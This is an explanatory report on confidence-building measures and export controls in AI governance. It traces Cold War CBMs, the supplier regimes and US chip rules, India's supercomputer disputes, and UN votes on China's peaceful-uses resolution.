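# Confidence-building measures in AI governance when developing states distrust Western-led controls

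## What are confidence-building measures and export controls?

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step that states take to reduce suspicion between them without limiting what any of them may own. For example, a government may announce a military exercise in advance, open a hotline, exchange data on its laboratories or let foreign officers visit a base. CBMs in which a state discloses information to other states are called transparency measures. An export control is a legal requirement to get government permission before sending listed goods, software or knowledge abroad.

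Diplomats and researchers have started to propose confidence-building measures (CBMs) for artificial intelligence (AI). The United States requires licences to export the advanced chips that companies use to train and run AI models, and many developing states see such controls as a way for the United States and its allies to keep a technological lead. The governments that offer these states transparency may therefore be the same ones that decide which chips they can buy.

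### From Helsinki to Vienna

Washington and Moscow had a crisis hotline from 1963, before anyone spoke of "confidence-building measures". In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Puscas traces the term's entry into diplomacy to *The Helsinki Final Act* (1975) of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe. The 35 participants were the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and nearly every European country, including neutral Switzerland and non-aligned Yugoslavia. They worried that a large military exercise could serve as cover for a surprise attack, so each state was to notify all the others at least 21 days before any exercise of more than 25,000 troops, though inviting observers remained optional.

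States kept the promise unevenly. In January 1976, a British minister told Parliament that NATO members had so far notified seven exercises, including all the major ones above the threshold (Hansard, 1976). Wolfgang Richter, a retired colonel who had advised Germany's mission to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), the conference's successor, writes in an article for the OSCE that states notified 72 large manoeuvres between 1975 and 1986, and that observers attended 47 of them under narrow restrictions. East–West relations worsened in those years, and the CBMs did little to improve them.

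The Stockholm Document of 1986 lowered the notification threshold to 13,000 troops or 300 battle tanks, doubled the notice period to 42 days and required states to invite observers to exercises of 17,000 troops or more. A state that doubted another's account could demand an inspection. The other state had to answer within 24 hours and admit inspectors within 36, but it did not have to accept more than three inspections a year. The first Vienna Document, in 1990, added a yearly exchange of data on force structures and major weapons. States have revised it several times, and the current version, the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011*, is politically rather than legally binding. By 2012 the thresholds were 9,000 troops for notification and 13,000 for observation, according to the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012).

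A CBM addresses the particular fear it was designed for, so even the lower thresholds could miss dangerous deployments. The OSCE acknowledged in 2010 that the deployments before the August 2008 war in Georgia had been too small to require anyone to invite observers.

The Helsinki measures addressed fear between two military blocs of comparable strength. Each had large armies and reason to worry about the other's, so they exchanged information. Smaller European countries, which had pressed for the measures, also benefited because they were alarmed by military exercises near their borders. A developing state that buys AI chips, by contrast, distrusts the rules themselves and the government that writes them. It usually has no advanced chip industry to open up in exchange, and 21 days' notice of a new licensing rule would not change what the rule stops it from buying.

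### Arms limits, verification and export controls

CBMs are easy to confuse with arms control. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which NATO and Warsaw Pact members concluded in 1990, capped the number of tanks and other heavy weapons each side could hold. The Vienna Document sets no such caps, but it does contain some restraints. Under the Stockholm rules, for example, a state could not hold an exercise of more than 75,000 troops unless it had announced it in the calendar for the second year ahead. Such provisions limit an army's activities but not its weapons. Puscas classes them as "constraint" CBMs and notes that states have agreed to them less often in multilateral talks than to transparency and cooperation measures.

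Verification means checking a declaration or promise. Some CBMs include verification, such as the Stockholm inspections, but a state can also disclose a great deal that nobody has the right to check.

States use CBMs to share information and export controls to withhold goods. The two can look alike in practice because export controls also involve inspections. In an end-use check, officials confirm that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be and that the buyer uses them as declared. They may ask the same questions as a Stockholm inspector, but the buyer can lose its supply if it gives a bad answer. The supplier also inspects the buyer without giving the buyer a matching right to inspect it.

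### How an export licence works

An exporter first checks whether its product is on a control list. Many controlled items are "dual-use", meaning they have both civilian and military or similar applications. The US list has separate entries for the most powerful AI chips (3A090) and computers that contain them (4A090). The exporter then considers the destination, the customer and the intended use, any of which can make a licence necessary. If no exception applies, the company must seek a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the branch of the US Commerce Department that administers dual-use controls. Officials review the application under a stated presumption. A presumption of approval means they grant the licence unless they find a reason to refuse it, while a presumption of denial means they refuse it unless the applicant shows why they should grant it.

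The US Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which covered worldwide sales of AI chips, shows how much export controls can vary from one buyer to the next. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a licence requirement for every destination, with exceptions for 18 allies and partners and for small orders. Officials would presume approval for many of the remaining countries, up to a national cap, and presume denial for the most sensitive ones. The US government never enforced the rule and has since rescinded it.

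US controls still apply after a chip is exported, covering re-exports to a third country and transfers within the country of destination. As National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, the US rule of 16 November 2026 extends them to remote access. This means renting computing power in a data centre abroad without ever owning or importing the chips. A data centre anywhere in the world needs a US licence to use new chips to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or in other countries on a US restricted list. If the centre takes on such a customer later, the requirement can also cover chips it has already installed. Exporters must obtain and keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership. A Malaysian operator that buys American chips therefore has a continuing duty to account for its clients,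 and the US government decides whether that account is acceptable.

### The supplier regimes, and CoCom before them

If buyers can get the same goods from another country, an export control by one country achieves little and sends the sale to a competitor. *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey, 2023), a report for the US Congress, gives these as the two reasons the United States seeks partners. Exporting states have formed four informal groups, called supplier regimes, that agree on common control lists.

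| Supplier regime | Formed | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1974–75 | Nuclear materials, equipment and technology |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Goods usable for chemical and biological weapons |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles and drones able to deliver weapons of mass destruction, and related dual-use goods |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and related dual-use goods |

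All four regimes decide by consensus, and none can enforce its lists, which take effect only when each member writes them into national law. The nuclear group and the chemical and biological group work alongside disarmament treaties that have far more members than the groups do. This gives rise to the peaceful-uses argument that treaty members have a right to civilian technology and that the regimes wrongly restrict it. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 requires every state to keep weapons of mass destruction out of the hands of non-state groups, and many states outside the regimes meet that duty by copying the regimes' lists, even though they had no vote on them.

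An ancestor of these regimes, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), was more plainly meant to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet Union and its allies. It began work in January 1950 under an agreement between the United States and eight West European countries. Its members concealed its existence until 1953 and never published its lists. A member needed the consent of all the others to sell the most sensitive goods to a forbidden destination. Casey writes that the United States, as its partners noticed, both requested and vetoed more of these exceptions than any other member.

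CoCom closed on 31 March 1994, when West European governments wanted to draw Russia into the world economy. The Wassenaar Arrangement took over its field two years later on quite different terms. According to its founding documents, it is not directed against any state or group of states. Any country may apply to join, Russia is a member, and no member can veto another's sale. Casey therefore considers Wassenaar a successor to CoCom only in the sense that it came afterward.

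That seems right about the rules, but in practice the regimes differed less from CoCom. The Nuclear Suppliers Group took shape after India's nuclear test of 1974. When Wassenaar began, a senior US official said that all its participants had policies against selling arms and sensitive military technology to Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, and that the United States would insist on the same from new members. Governments that see the regimes as a continuation of CoCom therefore have some evidence for their view.

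### Agreed controls and unilateral ones

States may also impose unilateral controls, which have not been agreed in any regime. In a 2026 paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta distinguish sharply between the two kinds. Controls agreed in a regime apply regardless of the destination country and rest on shared aims of non-proliferation and international security. Unilateral controls serve what the imposing state sees as its own interests, and they often single out a target.

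The US rules on AI chips are unilateral. Since 2018, the United States has increasingly restricted sales of advanced semiconductors to China, often going beyond the regimes' lists. It has sought similar restrictions from other countries, and by early 2023 Japan and the Netherlands had reportedly agreed to limits on chipmaking equipment. But such deals are ad hoc understandings among a few suppliers. The United States has bypassed Wassenaar partly because Russia can block additions to the Wassenaar lists and has done so. US commitment to Wassenaar has also weakened, and in March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to its meetings. China has also imposed its own controls on critical minerals, which go far beyond anything the regimes have agreed.

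The Bureau of Industry and Security says its 2022 and 2023 controls are meant to restrict China's ability to buy or make advanced chips critical for military advantage. Bromley and Maletta add a second aim, to maintain US technological leadership. A third country could accept the first aim and still resent being restricted for the sake of the second. Several third countries now face restrictions themselves, because the November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The stated reason is a higher than normal risk of diversion, in which an approved buyer passes goods to a forbidden one. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates.

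### Why chips are the point of control

AI development needs data, skilled people, software and compute, the processing power that advanced chips supply. Of these, only compute depends on a physical product that customs officers can stop. Very few firms can make these chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC fabricates them in Taiwan, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. A government with influence over these companies can restrict most of the world's supply.

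Chips can also be counted. US rules measure them by "total processing performance", which multiplies the number of operations a chip performs per second by the length of the numbers it handles. The November 2026 rule sets its threshold for remote access at 12 million units, or about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, are much harder to police because anyone with access to the file can copy it. The 2025 Diffusion Rule controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models as well as chips, but the November 2026 rule dropped the control on weights.

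Controlling chips is practical because supply is concentrated, but the controls can be evaded. Smugglers can move chips across borders, and companies can rent computing power abroad without importing any. The concentration of supply also explains much of the resentment, since it leaves a handful of governments to decide who gets chips.

### Which states count as developing

No treaty defines "developing state". This report uses the term for members of the Group of 77 (G77) or the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM). The G77 is a coalition of more than 130 countries that negotiate together at the UN on economic questions. The NAM is a group of about 120 mostly developing states outside the major military blocs, and it often takes common positions on disarmament. Membership of BRICS, the group that Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa formed and have since enlarged, helps show a government's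 political alignment, but it is a poor test of development because the group includes Russia. China often speaks alongside the G77 and is an observer in the NAM, but this report discusses it mainly as the chief target of US chip controls and as a rival supplier.

Some states are hard to classify. Singapore, one of the richest countries in the world per head, belongs to both the G77 and the NAM. So does the United Arab Emirates, which is also rich and a member of BRICS. Brazil is in the G77 and helped to found BRICS, but it is only an observer in the NAM, and it belongs to both the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime, whose controls once targeted it. India, whose nuclear test prompted the creation of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, has joined the other three regimes while remaining in the NAM. A government that helps to run a supplier regime can therefore also be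 party to a common NAM statement against such regimes.

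## Why do many developing states see export controls as instruments of dominance?

Members of the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM) have complained for many years that trade restrictions keep them from civilian technology to which disarmament treaties entitle them. They point to the wording of three treaties and to suppliers' past refusals to sell, and the refusals support their case better than the wording does. India's history is especially useful because it includes a dispute over American supercomputers in the 1980s, an early case of a control on computing power.

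### The peaceful-uses argument

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT) of 1968 divides its members into states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 and states that promise never to acquire one. Developing states see Article IV as what they receive in return for that promise. It recognises every member's "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination". Members also commit to facilitating the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and those able to help others are to do so with the needs of developing areas in mind.

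Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 repeats much of this wording for biological agents and toxins. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 goes further. Article XI bars members from restricting peaceful trade in chemicals among themselves in ways that are incompatible with their treaty obligations, "including those in any international agreements". Members must also review their national rules on chemical trade to make them consistent with the treaty's purpose.

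The argument then runs from these texts to the supplier regimes in four steps:

1. Treaty members have a right to take part in the exchange of civilian technology, and the other members have promised to help.
2. The treaties have their own ways of catching cheats, such as inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), so a member that passes them has shown that its purposes are peaceful.
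3. The supplier regimes still decide among themselves which goods need a licence, and their members refuse or delay sales to treaty members in good standing.
4. The suppliers are therefore breaking their promise, and since they also choose who may join the regimes, they are discriminating.

A government can accept all four steps and still think that suppliers are sincerely worried about weapons. The charge of dominance adds the claim that suppliers restrict technology to protect their own industries or their lead. Some critics call the regimes "a cartel", a label that the Elcano Royal Institute's *Multilateral export controls* rejects as unfair.

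### What the treaties oblige suppliers to do

Members can facilitate an exchange without handing over a particular machine. Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024) point out in a background paper that none of the three treaties obliges a member to transfer technology, and that all of them set conditions the importer must meet first. The nuclear right in Article IV of the NPT applies only "in conformity with Articles I and II", which prohibit the spread of nuclear weapons. Article III forbids members to supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounting and inspection. The NPT therefore requires its members to apply some export controls.

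Critics can cite the same article, which requires members to apply safeguards in a way that avoids "hampering the economic or technological development" of other members. Its export condition covers only nuclear material and specially designed equipment, whereas the Nuclear Suppliers Group also controls dual-use goods such as machine tools. A supplier therefore cannot claim that Article III requires it to refuse a machine tool to an inspected civilian plant. The recognised nuclear-weapon states can cite Article I, which forbids them to assist another state "in any way" to make the bomb, but that clause does not bind suppliers such as Germany or Japan.

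The dispute over the CWC is about whether the Australia Group's export controls are "incompatible" with the treaty. Zanders and French (1999), in *Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, describe Articles I and XI as symbols of the conflicting expectations of industrialised and developing countries. Article I forbids members to help anyone, in any way, to do what the treaty prohibits. Suppliers can argue that checking licences for a nerve-gas ingredient fulfils this duty and so cannot be incompatible with the treaty. Critics can reply that the CWC already has inspectors and its own limits on chemical exports, and that Article XI forbids members to use the treaty as grounds for measures it neither provides for nor permits. On that view, members gave up the right to add the Australia Group's controls.

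The text allows both readings. OPCW's *Components of an Agreed Framework for the Full Implementation of Article XI* (2011) records the treaty members' agreement that "full, effective and non-discriminatory" implementation of the article was essential to the treaty's purpose. The dispute over the supplier regimes continued after that agreement.

The argument is weakest for biology, where its second step fails. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, so no treaty body can vouch for a buyer and suppliers have to judge buyers themselves.

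It is thus hard to argue that supplier regimes violate the NPT or the BWC merely by existing, and the same argument about the CWC is open to dispute. It is sounder to argue that suppliers may control exports but need a weapons-related reason to refuse one, because they have promised not to hold back treaty members' development needlessly. Protecting a commercial lead would not be such a reason.

The CWC is a political bargain as well as a legal one. Its inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants, including those in countries that have never owned or feared chemical weapons. Zanders and French argue that for many developing countries with few security disputes, Article XI may be the only reason to join. A government that accepts inspections for that reason and then cannot buy equipment for its plants will feel cheated, however its lawyers interpret "incompatible".

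The Elcano paper notes that the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement are not based on a comparable treaty. Controls on AI chips aren't either. A government that objects to a chip rule on peaceful-uses grounds can appeal to the principle but has no treaty article to cite.

### India's test and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

India could not cite Article IV either, because it had refused to join the NPT, as had Israel and Pakistan. It objected to the treaty's division of the world into states that could keep nuclear weapons and states that could not. Its refusal still counted against it in the 1990s, when US law required companies to notify the government before shipping a supercomputer to any of the three countries, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Should We Sell Supercomputers to Algeria?*.

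Zanders and French write that India kept its nuclear programme civilian even after China defeated it in 1962, but that this policy broke down when China exploded a nuclear device in 1964. On 18 May 1974, India exploded its own device and called the explosion peaceful. The phrase was less strange then than it sounds now, because Article V of the NPT promises members the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, although it leaves the making of the explosives to the nuclear-weapon states. The plutonium for India's device came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. In *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*, a report for *The Washington Post*, Auerbach (1993) writes that American intelligence analysts saw the test as a major step in a secret weapons programme.

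After India used civilian supplies to make a nuclear explosive, seven suppliers met in London in 1975 to agree on common conditions for nuclear exports. Their meetings grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Supporters of export controls can cite India's explosive as the danger that controls are supposed to prevent. Critics can reply that India had not broken the NPT, which it had never joined, and that four of the seven governments had nuclear weapons themselves. One of the four was the Soviet Union, so the group was never purely Western.

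### The Cray computers and the PARAM

In the mid-1980s, India asked to buy an American supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* (The Christian Science Monitor, December 1986) reported that the machine could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while less powerful ones needed more than 150. It could also help design nuclear weapons and break codes. American officials worried that India would use it for defence, or that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier.

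Negotiators were deadlocked over safeguards for a year. The United States wanted Americans to operate the computer and make surprise inspections, and India rejected both as infringements of its sovereignty. By December 1986, the Americans had reportedly dropped these demands. India also wanted the latest models. N. Seshagiri, who led computer development for the Indian government, said that if the Americans were throwing older machines "into the garbage pit", India would not pull them out.

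Ten months later, in October 1987, India settled for a single-processor Cray XMP-14 instead of the two-processor XMP-24 it had requested. The two governments agreed on a price of $20 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. No other developing country had received clearance for that model. The following month K. Natwar Singh, a minister of state for external affairs, defended the purchase in a written answer to the upper house of parliament (Rajya Sabha, *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A*, 1987). He wrote that the United States did not consider the XMP-24 "releasable", but that the XMP-14 met India's needs and its processor was identical to the XMP-24's. India signed the contract on 5 May 1988, another minister told the Rajya Sabha (1988).

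Indian accounts often describe this simply as a refusal. The Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), which the government set up to build supercomputers in India, attributes its creation in 1988 to an American "denial". *A success story*, a promotional feature in Frontline, dates the centre's creation to March 1988, five months after the agreement on the XMP-14 and two months before the contract. India therefore already had an offer of a smaller machine, with conditions attached, when it started its own programme.

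Even the computer's model is uncertain. Nearly a decade after installation, Business Standard reported that the weather centre's machine was an XMP-216, which in Cray's numbering means two processors and more memory. The United States may have later allowed a larger computer, since the 1987 agreement provided for regular consultations on India's growing needs, or one of the accounts may be wrong about the model.

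The conditions were strict. *Fray over Cray*, a 1996 article by Martin and Raghuram, reports that the weather centre's Cray stayed under direct American security until 1994 and that the United States barred its use for space and nuclear research. Auerbach cites a May 1992 Indian newspaper report that the centre turned away scientists who had asked to use the machine for urgent calculations on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. Cray, the manufacturer, rightly presented the refusal as evidence that the safeguards worked. The request was also evidence that India's weapons designers wanted the computer, as American officials had feared.

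A second sale failed altogether. Cray built a $10 million XMP-EA computer for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. Officials in the George H. W. Bush administration argued for two years about how to keep it from being diverted to weapons work, and in December 1992 India gave up waiting. No other customer wanted the computer, and by March 1993 technicians at Cray's Wisconsin factory were using it to test spare parts.

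By then India had an alternative. C-DAC had set out to build a computer with a peak speed above one gigaflop (a billion calculations a second), and it delivered the PARAM 8000 in July 1991 after 300 person-years of work, according to its *Supercomputing in India*. The design linked many small processors, each working on part of a problem. Auerbach reported in 1993 that PARAM machines cost about $350,000, compared with $10 million for a basic Cray, and that the newest was 28 times as powerful as the computer India had tried to buy, though far behind Cray's best. Buyers included universities in Canada, Britain and Germany.

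Speed comparisons made the PARAM look better than it was in practice. Martin and Raghuram found that buyers had to write or adapt their own programs for it. A former C-DAC engineer who had moved to Cray's parent company said that the weather centre's forecasting program had run unstably on the PARAM and given inexact results. C-DAC's director replied that the program was written for a Cray and that the PARAM had still met the benchmarks. Both men had a commercial interest in the dispute, so the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre's plans are better evidence. This nuclear laboratory had built its own parallel computers because it could not get a Cray, but it was planning to buy one by 1996 for its fastest work.

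India's PARAM 8000 supercomputer ran on processors from Inmos, a British company. India had got around a control on finished supercomputers by buying components that were easier to obtain. This is harder to do with AI chips, because the components themselves are controlled.

Americans disagreed about whether the policy had worked. Cray's director of international trade affairs complained that the US government had "created competition" for its own companies. India could also use the computers it built in its nuclear programme without conditions, and sell them to anyone it liked. Gary Milhollin, who directed the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group that favoured tight controls, thought the policy had worked because India had to build its own machine. He argued that a man's ability to make a pistol was no reason to sell him an assault rifle.

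He had grounds for concern about India's intentions. According to the Wisconsin Project, the director of the CIA had told Congress in 1989 that India appeared to be designing a hydrogen bomb. In 1996, an American company shipped a supercomputer to the same institute in Bangalore that had waited in vain for its Cray. The Washington Post's *Made in America?* (1998) describes the institute as a key missile research site. India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The controls did not stop the weapons programme, but this history cannot show how much they slowed it.

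The way Americans argued for the controls also did not help India accept them. An article in The Washington Post (1990) opposed selling supercomputers to Brazil, Israel and India. All three had elected governments, but the article opened with a warning about "Third-World tyrants" armed with missiles and atomic bombs.

### Rocket engines and reactor fuel

In 1991, India's space agency ordered rocket engines and the technology to make them from Glavkosmos, a Soviet state company. The engines were cryogenic, meaning they burned fuel stored as an extremely cold liquid. The United States considered the deal a breach of the missile regime's guidelines and in May 1992 imposed two years of sanctions on both buyer and seller. In July 1993, Russia agreed to withhold the technology and sold India finished engines instead.

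Indian critics argued that cryogenic engines make poor weapons because crews need hours to fuel them, and that Western companies were competing to launch the same satellites. The United States could answer that, as Auerbach noted, India was building missiles able to carry a nuclear warhead as part of its space programme. Even so, suspicion of a commercial motive is harder to dismiss here than in the Cray case, because blocking the engine deal hurt a competitor, while holding up the Cray sales cost an American company money.

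The engine controls also held India back more than the computer controls did. India had the PARAM supercomputer within about three years of starting, but did not successfully launch a satellite with its own cryogenic engine until January 2014.

India won an exemption from the rules on nuclear trade before the engine was ready. Since 1992, members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group had sold reactors and fuel only to states that placed all their nuclear facilities under safeguards, with an exception for the five recognised nuclear powers. India could not meet this condition without giving up its weapons. On 6 September 2008, after lobbying by the United States, the group waived the condition for India's civilian facilities. The group did not require India to join the NPT, but India promised to separate these facilities from its military ones, continue its moratorium on testing and follow the guidelines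 of the nuclear and missile regimes.

This ended more than three decades of restrictions on India. It set a bad precedent for developing states that had joined the NPT and renounced nuclear weapons, because India had done neither and now had access to the trade that Article IV had promised them. They could reasonably conclude that a supplier regime relaxes its rules for a country the United States wants as a partner.

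### From target to member

India joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in June 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 2017 and the Australia Group in January 2018. It also applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but China blocked its admission in 2016.

One explanation is that India had always objected to being excluded from the regimes rather than to the controls themselves. The regimes had not rewritten their rules to suit India, but membership gave it a say in them and, because the regimes decide by consensus, a veto over changes. India's bid to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group also fits this explanation.

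Alternatively, India's interests may have changed. By 2016, it had its own nuclear weapons, rockets and supercomputers, so suppliers had less left to deny it. It also had technology to sell, and membership of the export control regimes would help it be seen as a responsible seller.

The order of events suggests that India was willing to live with rules made by others once those rules gave it access to what it wanted. It agreed to follow the guidelines of the nuclear and missile regimes years before it had a vote in any regime, in return for reactors and fuel. If the lack of a seat had been its main grievance, it should have held out for one.

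Membership has made India less vocal about the regimes, but it has not led India to defend them. India has abstained on China-sponsored UN resolutions criticising them. The Elcano paper describes a related pattern, in which governments join in criticising regimes they do not belong to but stay silent about those they belong to.

Few developing states could follow India's path. India had a huge market and nuclear weapons, and the United States wanted its friendship. A smaller country that objects to export controls cannot expect suppliers to offer it a waiver.

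### How much trade do the controls stop?

Members of export control regimes deny that the regimes hold back development. According to SIPRI, Western states have argued at the UN that all countries benefit from the regimes' guidelines and control lists, and that common standards make suppliers confident enough to sell sensitive goods at all. Some have added that there is no evidence that the regimes have a measurable effect on development. They cite studies in which countries that adopt export controls also trade more in high-technology goods. But countries that already trade heavily in such goods have the most reason to adopt controls, so the correlation does not show that controls help trade.

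The security case for export controls does not depend on that correlation. Western governments created the Australia Group after evidence emerged that Iraq had obtained much of the material for its chemical weapons through ordinary trade. *Challenges to Multilateral Export Controls* (Brockmann, 2019) explains that the regimes later widened their coverage in response to further cases, including the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Many of the states accused of withholding technology also depend on exports and have little reason to turn away legitimate customers. Developing states also help run the regimes. A recent South African chair of the Nuclear Suppliers Group promised "special consideration for the needs of developing states".

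The critics have not backed their complaint with figures. NAM statements do not show how much trade suppliers have refused, and the movement has not listed cases in which a supplier turned down a plainly peaceful request. This is a serious gap, since buyers know what they asked for and did not get.

Suppliers hold the fuller record but keep most of it private. Regime members confidentially tell one another about the licences they deny and, in the Wassenaar Arrangement, some they grant. SIPRI found that when the UN debated the question in 2024, delegations talked mostly about the share of trade that needs a licence and the numbers of licences issued and denied. This did little to clarify how far controls hinder peaceful uses. According to SIPRI, other research suggests that controls are only one of many obstacles and that sanctions often matter more.

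A low denial rate would count against the claim that controls choke development but, as India's experience shows, would not refute it. The XMP-14 would appear in American licensing statistics as an approval, although India had wanted a larger machine. The Bangalore Cray might not appear as a denial, because India withdrew before the US government decided. The Russian engines needed no American licence, so they would not appear in those statistics. Denial counts also leave out exporters who expect a refusal and never apply. But a denial does not always mean that a civilian project suffered, since the buyer may have found another seller or may have been building a missile. To measure the harm, researchers would have to follow a sample of requests from the buyer's first inquiry to what it finally obtained, including any delays and conditions.

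The motive for export controls is easier to document than the trade lost to them, at least for the United States. Maletta and Su note in a 2026 paper for SIPRI that the US openly counts technological leadership among its aims. The export control regimes are defended as a way to stop the spread of weapons, but that defence does not justify controls aimed at technological leadership. SIPRI's 2024 paper suggests that developing states may resent national controls and sanctions even more than they resent the regimes, and the US chip rules are national controls.

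China, which criticises the abuse of export controls at the UN, has also used its own to retaliate against the United States and Japan, and its licensing rules for critical minerals have delayed buyers in other countries. European importers have complained that Chinese officials take too long over licences and ask for too much information, including photographs of production lines. Indian officials made a similar complaint in 1986, when the United States wanted to inspect their computer without warning.

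## How widely is that view held, on the evidence of UN votes?

Since 2021, China has brought a resolution based on the peaceful-uses argument to the UN General Assembly four times, and support rose over the first three votes. In December 2024, 105 of the UN's 193 members voted for it, 53 voted against and 24 abstained. A majority of governments were therefore willing to endorse at least part of the complaint against export controls. But the Non-Aligned Movement has about 120 members, so at least about 15 of them did not vote for a text that repeats much of the movement's own position.

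UN members vote on such a text twice. The first vote takes place in October or November in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament and security and includes every member. The full Assembly, known as the plenary, then votes on what the committee has approved. The result is a recommendation, so it does not oblige any government to grant a licence.

### What the resolution asks for

The resolution is called *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (UN General Assembly, 2021). In its first operative paragraph, the Assembly urges members to take "concrete measures" to promote cooperation on materials, equipment and technology for peaceful purposes, and in particular not to maintain restrictions incompatible with their obligations. The sponsors kept this wording in 2022 and 2024. The request applies "without prejudice" to members'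 non-proliferation obligations, so a supplier that considers its controls compatible with the treaties can keep them.

The remaining paragraphs are about discussion. In 2021, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect members' views, including on "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries, and to report a year later. In 2022, it encouraged members to continue discussions based on that report. In 2024, it added that members might formulate "guiding principles". None of the three texts names a control that a supplier should lift.

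The Assembly goes further in the preamble, where it recognises an "inalienable right of all States" to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment and technology for peaceful purposes. The NPT uses similar words, but only for its own members and only for nuclear energy. A state outside that treaty could cite the resolution, and so could a buyer of AI chips. The 2021 draft qualified the right with the words "in accordance with relevant international obligations", but the sponsors had removed them from that sentence by the 2022 text. A resolution cannot create a treaty right, however, so a chip buyer would gain a political argument but not a legal one.

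China and its co-sponsors changed the target of their criticism in the UN General Assembly's 2024 text. Earlier versions said that non-proliferation arrangements, or supplier regimes, should be open to all states and impose "no restrictions" on technology that developing countries need for development. The 2024 version asks only that the regimes be "inclusive, in line with their respective mandates" and avoid "undue" restrictions, and it acknowledges that governments set them up to contribute to international security. But it adds a complaint about "unilateral coercive measures that violate international law", a UN phrase usually applied to sanctions that the Security Council has not authorised, and about attempts to impose such measures through the regimes.

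Criticism of the regimes thus softened, while criticism of national measures sharpened. This makes the resolution more relevant to the dispute over AI chips, since the US chip rules are national controls. The 2024 text doesn't mention chips, AI or the United States.

### How the vote changed

The table gives the plenary votes on China's resolution, its first committee vote, and a committee vote on a Russian draft about AI. The last column counts abstentions as votes cast.

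| Vote | Yes | No | Abstained | Did not vote | Yes share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| China's resolution, First Committee, November 2021 | 75 | 55 | 43 | 20 | 43% |
| China's resolution, plenary, December 2021 | 78 | 53 | 32 | 30 | 48% |
| China's resolution, plenary, December 2022 | 94 | 53 | 28 | 18 | 54% |
| China's resolution, plenary, December 2024 | 105 | 53 | 24 | 11 | 58% |
| Russia's AI draft, Second Committee, November 2026 | 79 | 57 | 42 | 15 | 44% |

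China gained 27 votes between the 2021 plenary vote and the one in the UN General Assembly's 2024 record. Abstentions fell by eight, the number of members that did not vote fell by 19, and the opposition stayed at 53. Individual countries may have changed sides and cancelled one another out, but China's net gain came from countries that had abstained or not voted, not from its opponents.

Some of this growth probably reflects attendance rather than opinion. The 2021 plenary vote took place on Christmas Eve, and 30 members did not vote. The later votes were in early December. Some of the countries missing in 2021 may have agreed with China all along. China's share of yes and no votes alone rose from 60 per cent to 66 per cent, a smaller increase than the table suggests.

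China submitted the resolution again in 2026. The First Committee approved it on 31 October, as Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026) reported, and the plenary adopted it on 4 December (both dates Beijing time). In *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, 万 and 曹 (2026) quote the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun as saying that it had again passed with a high vote. He gave no figures, and he could have said the same of the 58 per cent in 2024, so his claim is not evidence that support has grown since then.

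Guo did apply the resolution to AI. He said that the rapid development of AI and other new technologies was widening the gap between North and South, and that the resolution expressed developing countries' legitimate demands. He also condemned the abuse of export controls to build a "technological iron curtain".

The US chip rule of 16 November 2026 came between the committee and plenary votes. Comparing how each country voted at the two stages would give a rough test of whether the rule changed any country's position. The vote totals would be unreliable for this, because attendance can change a lot between the stages, as it did in 2021.

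### Reasons for and against

Some delegates explained their votes in November 2021, when the resolution was new. According to the UN's account of the meeting, Viet Nam supported it, saying that all states have a right to the transfer of technology for peaceful purposes. Switzerland voted against it, saying that its second and third operative paragraphs wrongly challenged the legitimacy of export control regimes. Those paragraphs asked for a report on "undue restrictions", so a government that voted for them arguably accepted that such restrictions existed.

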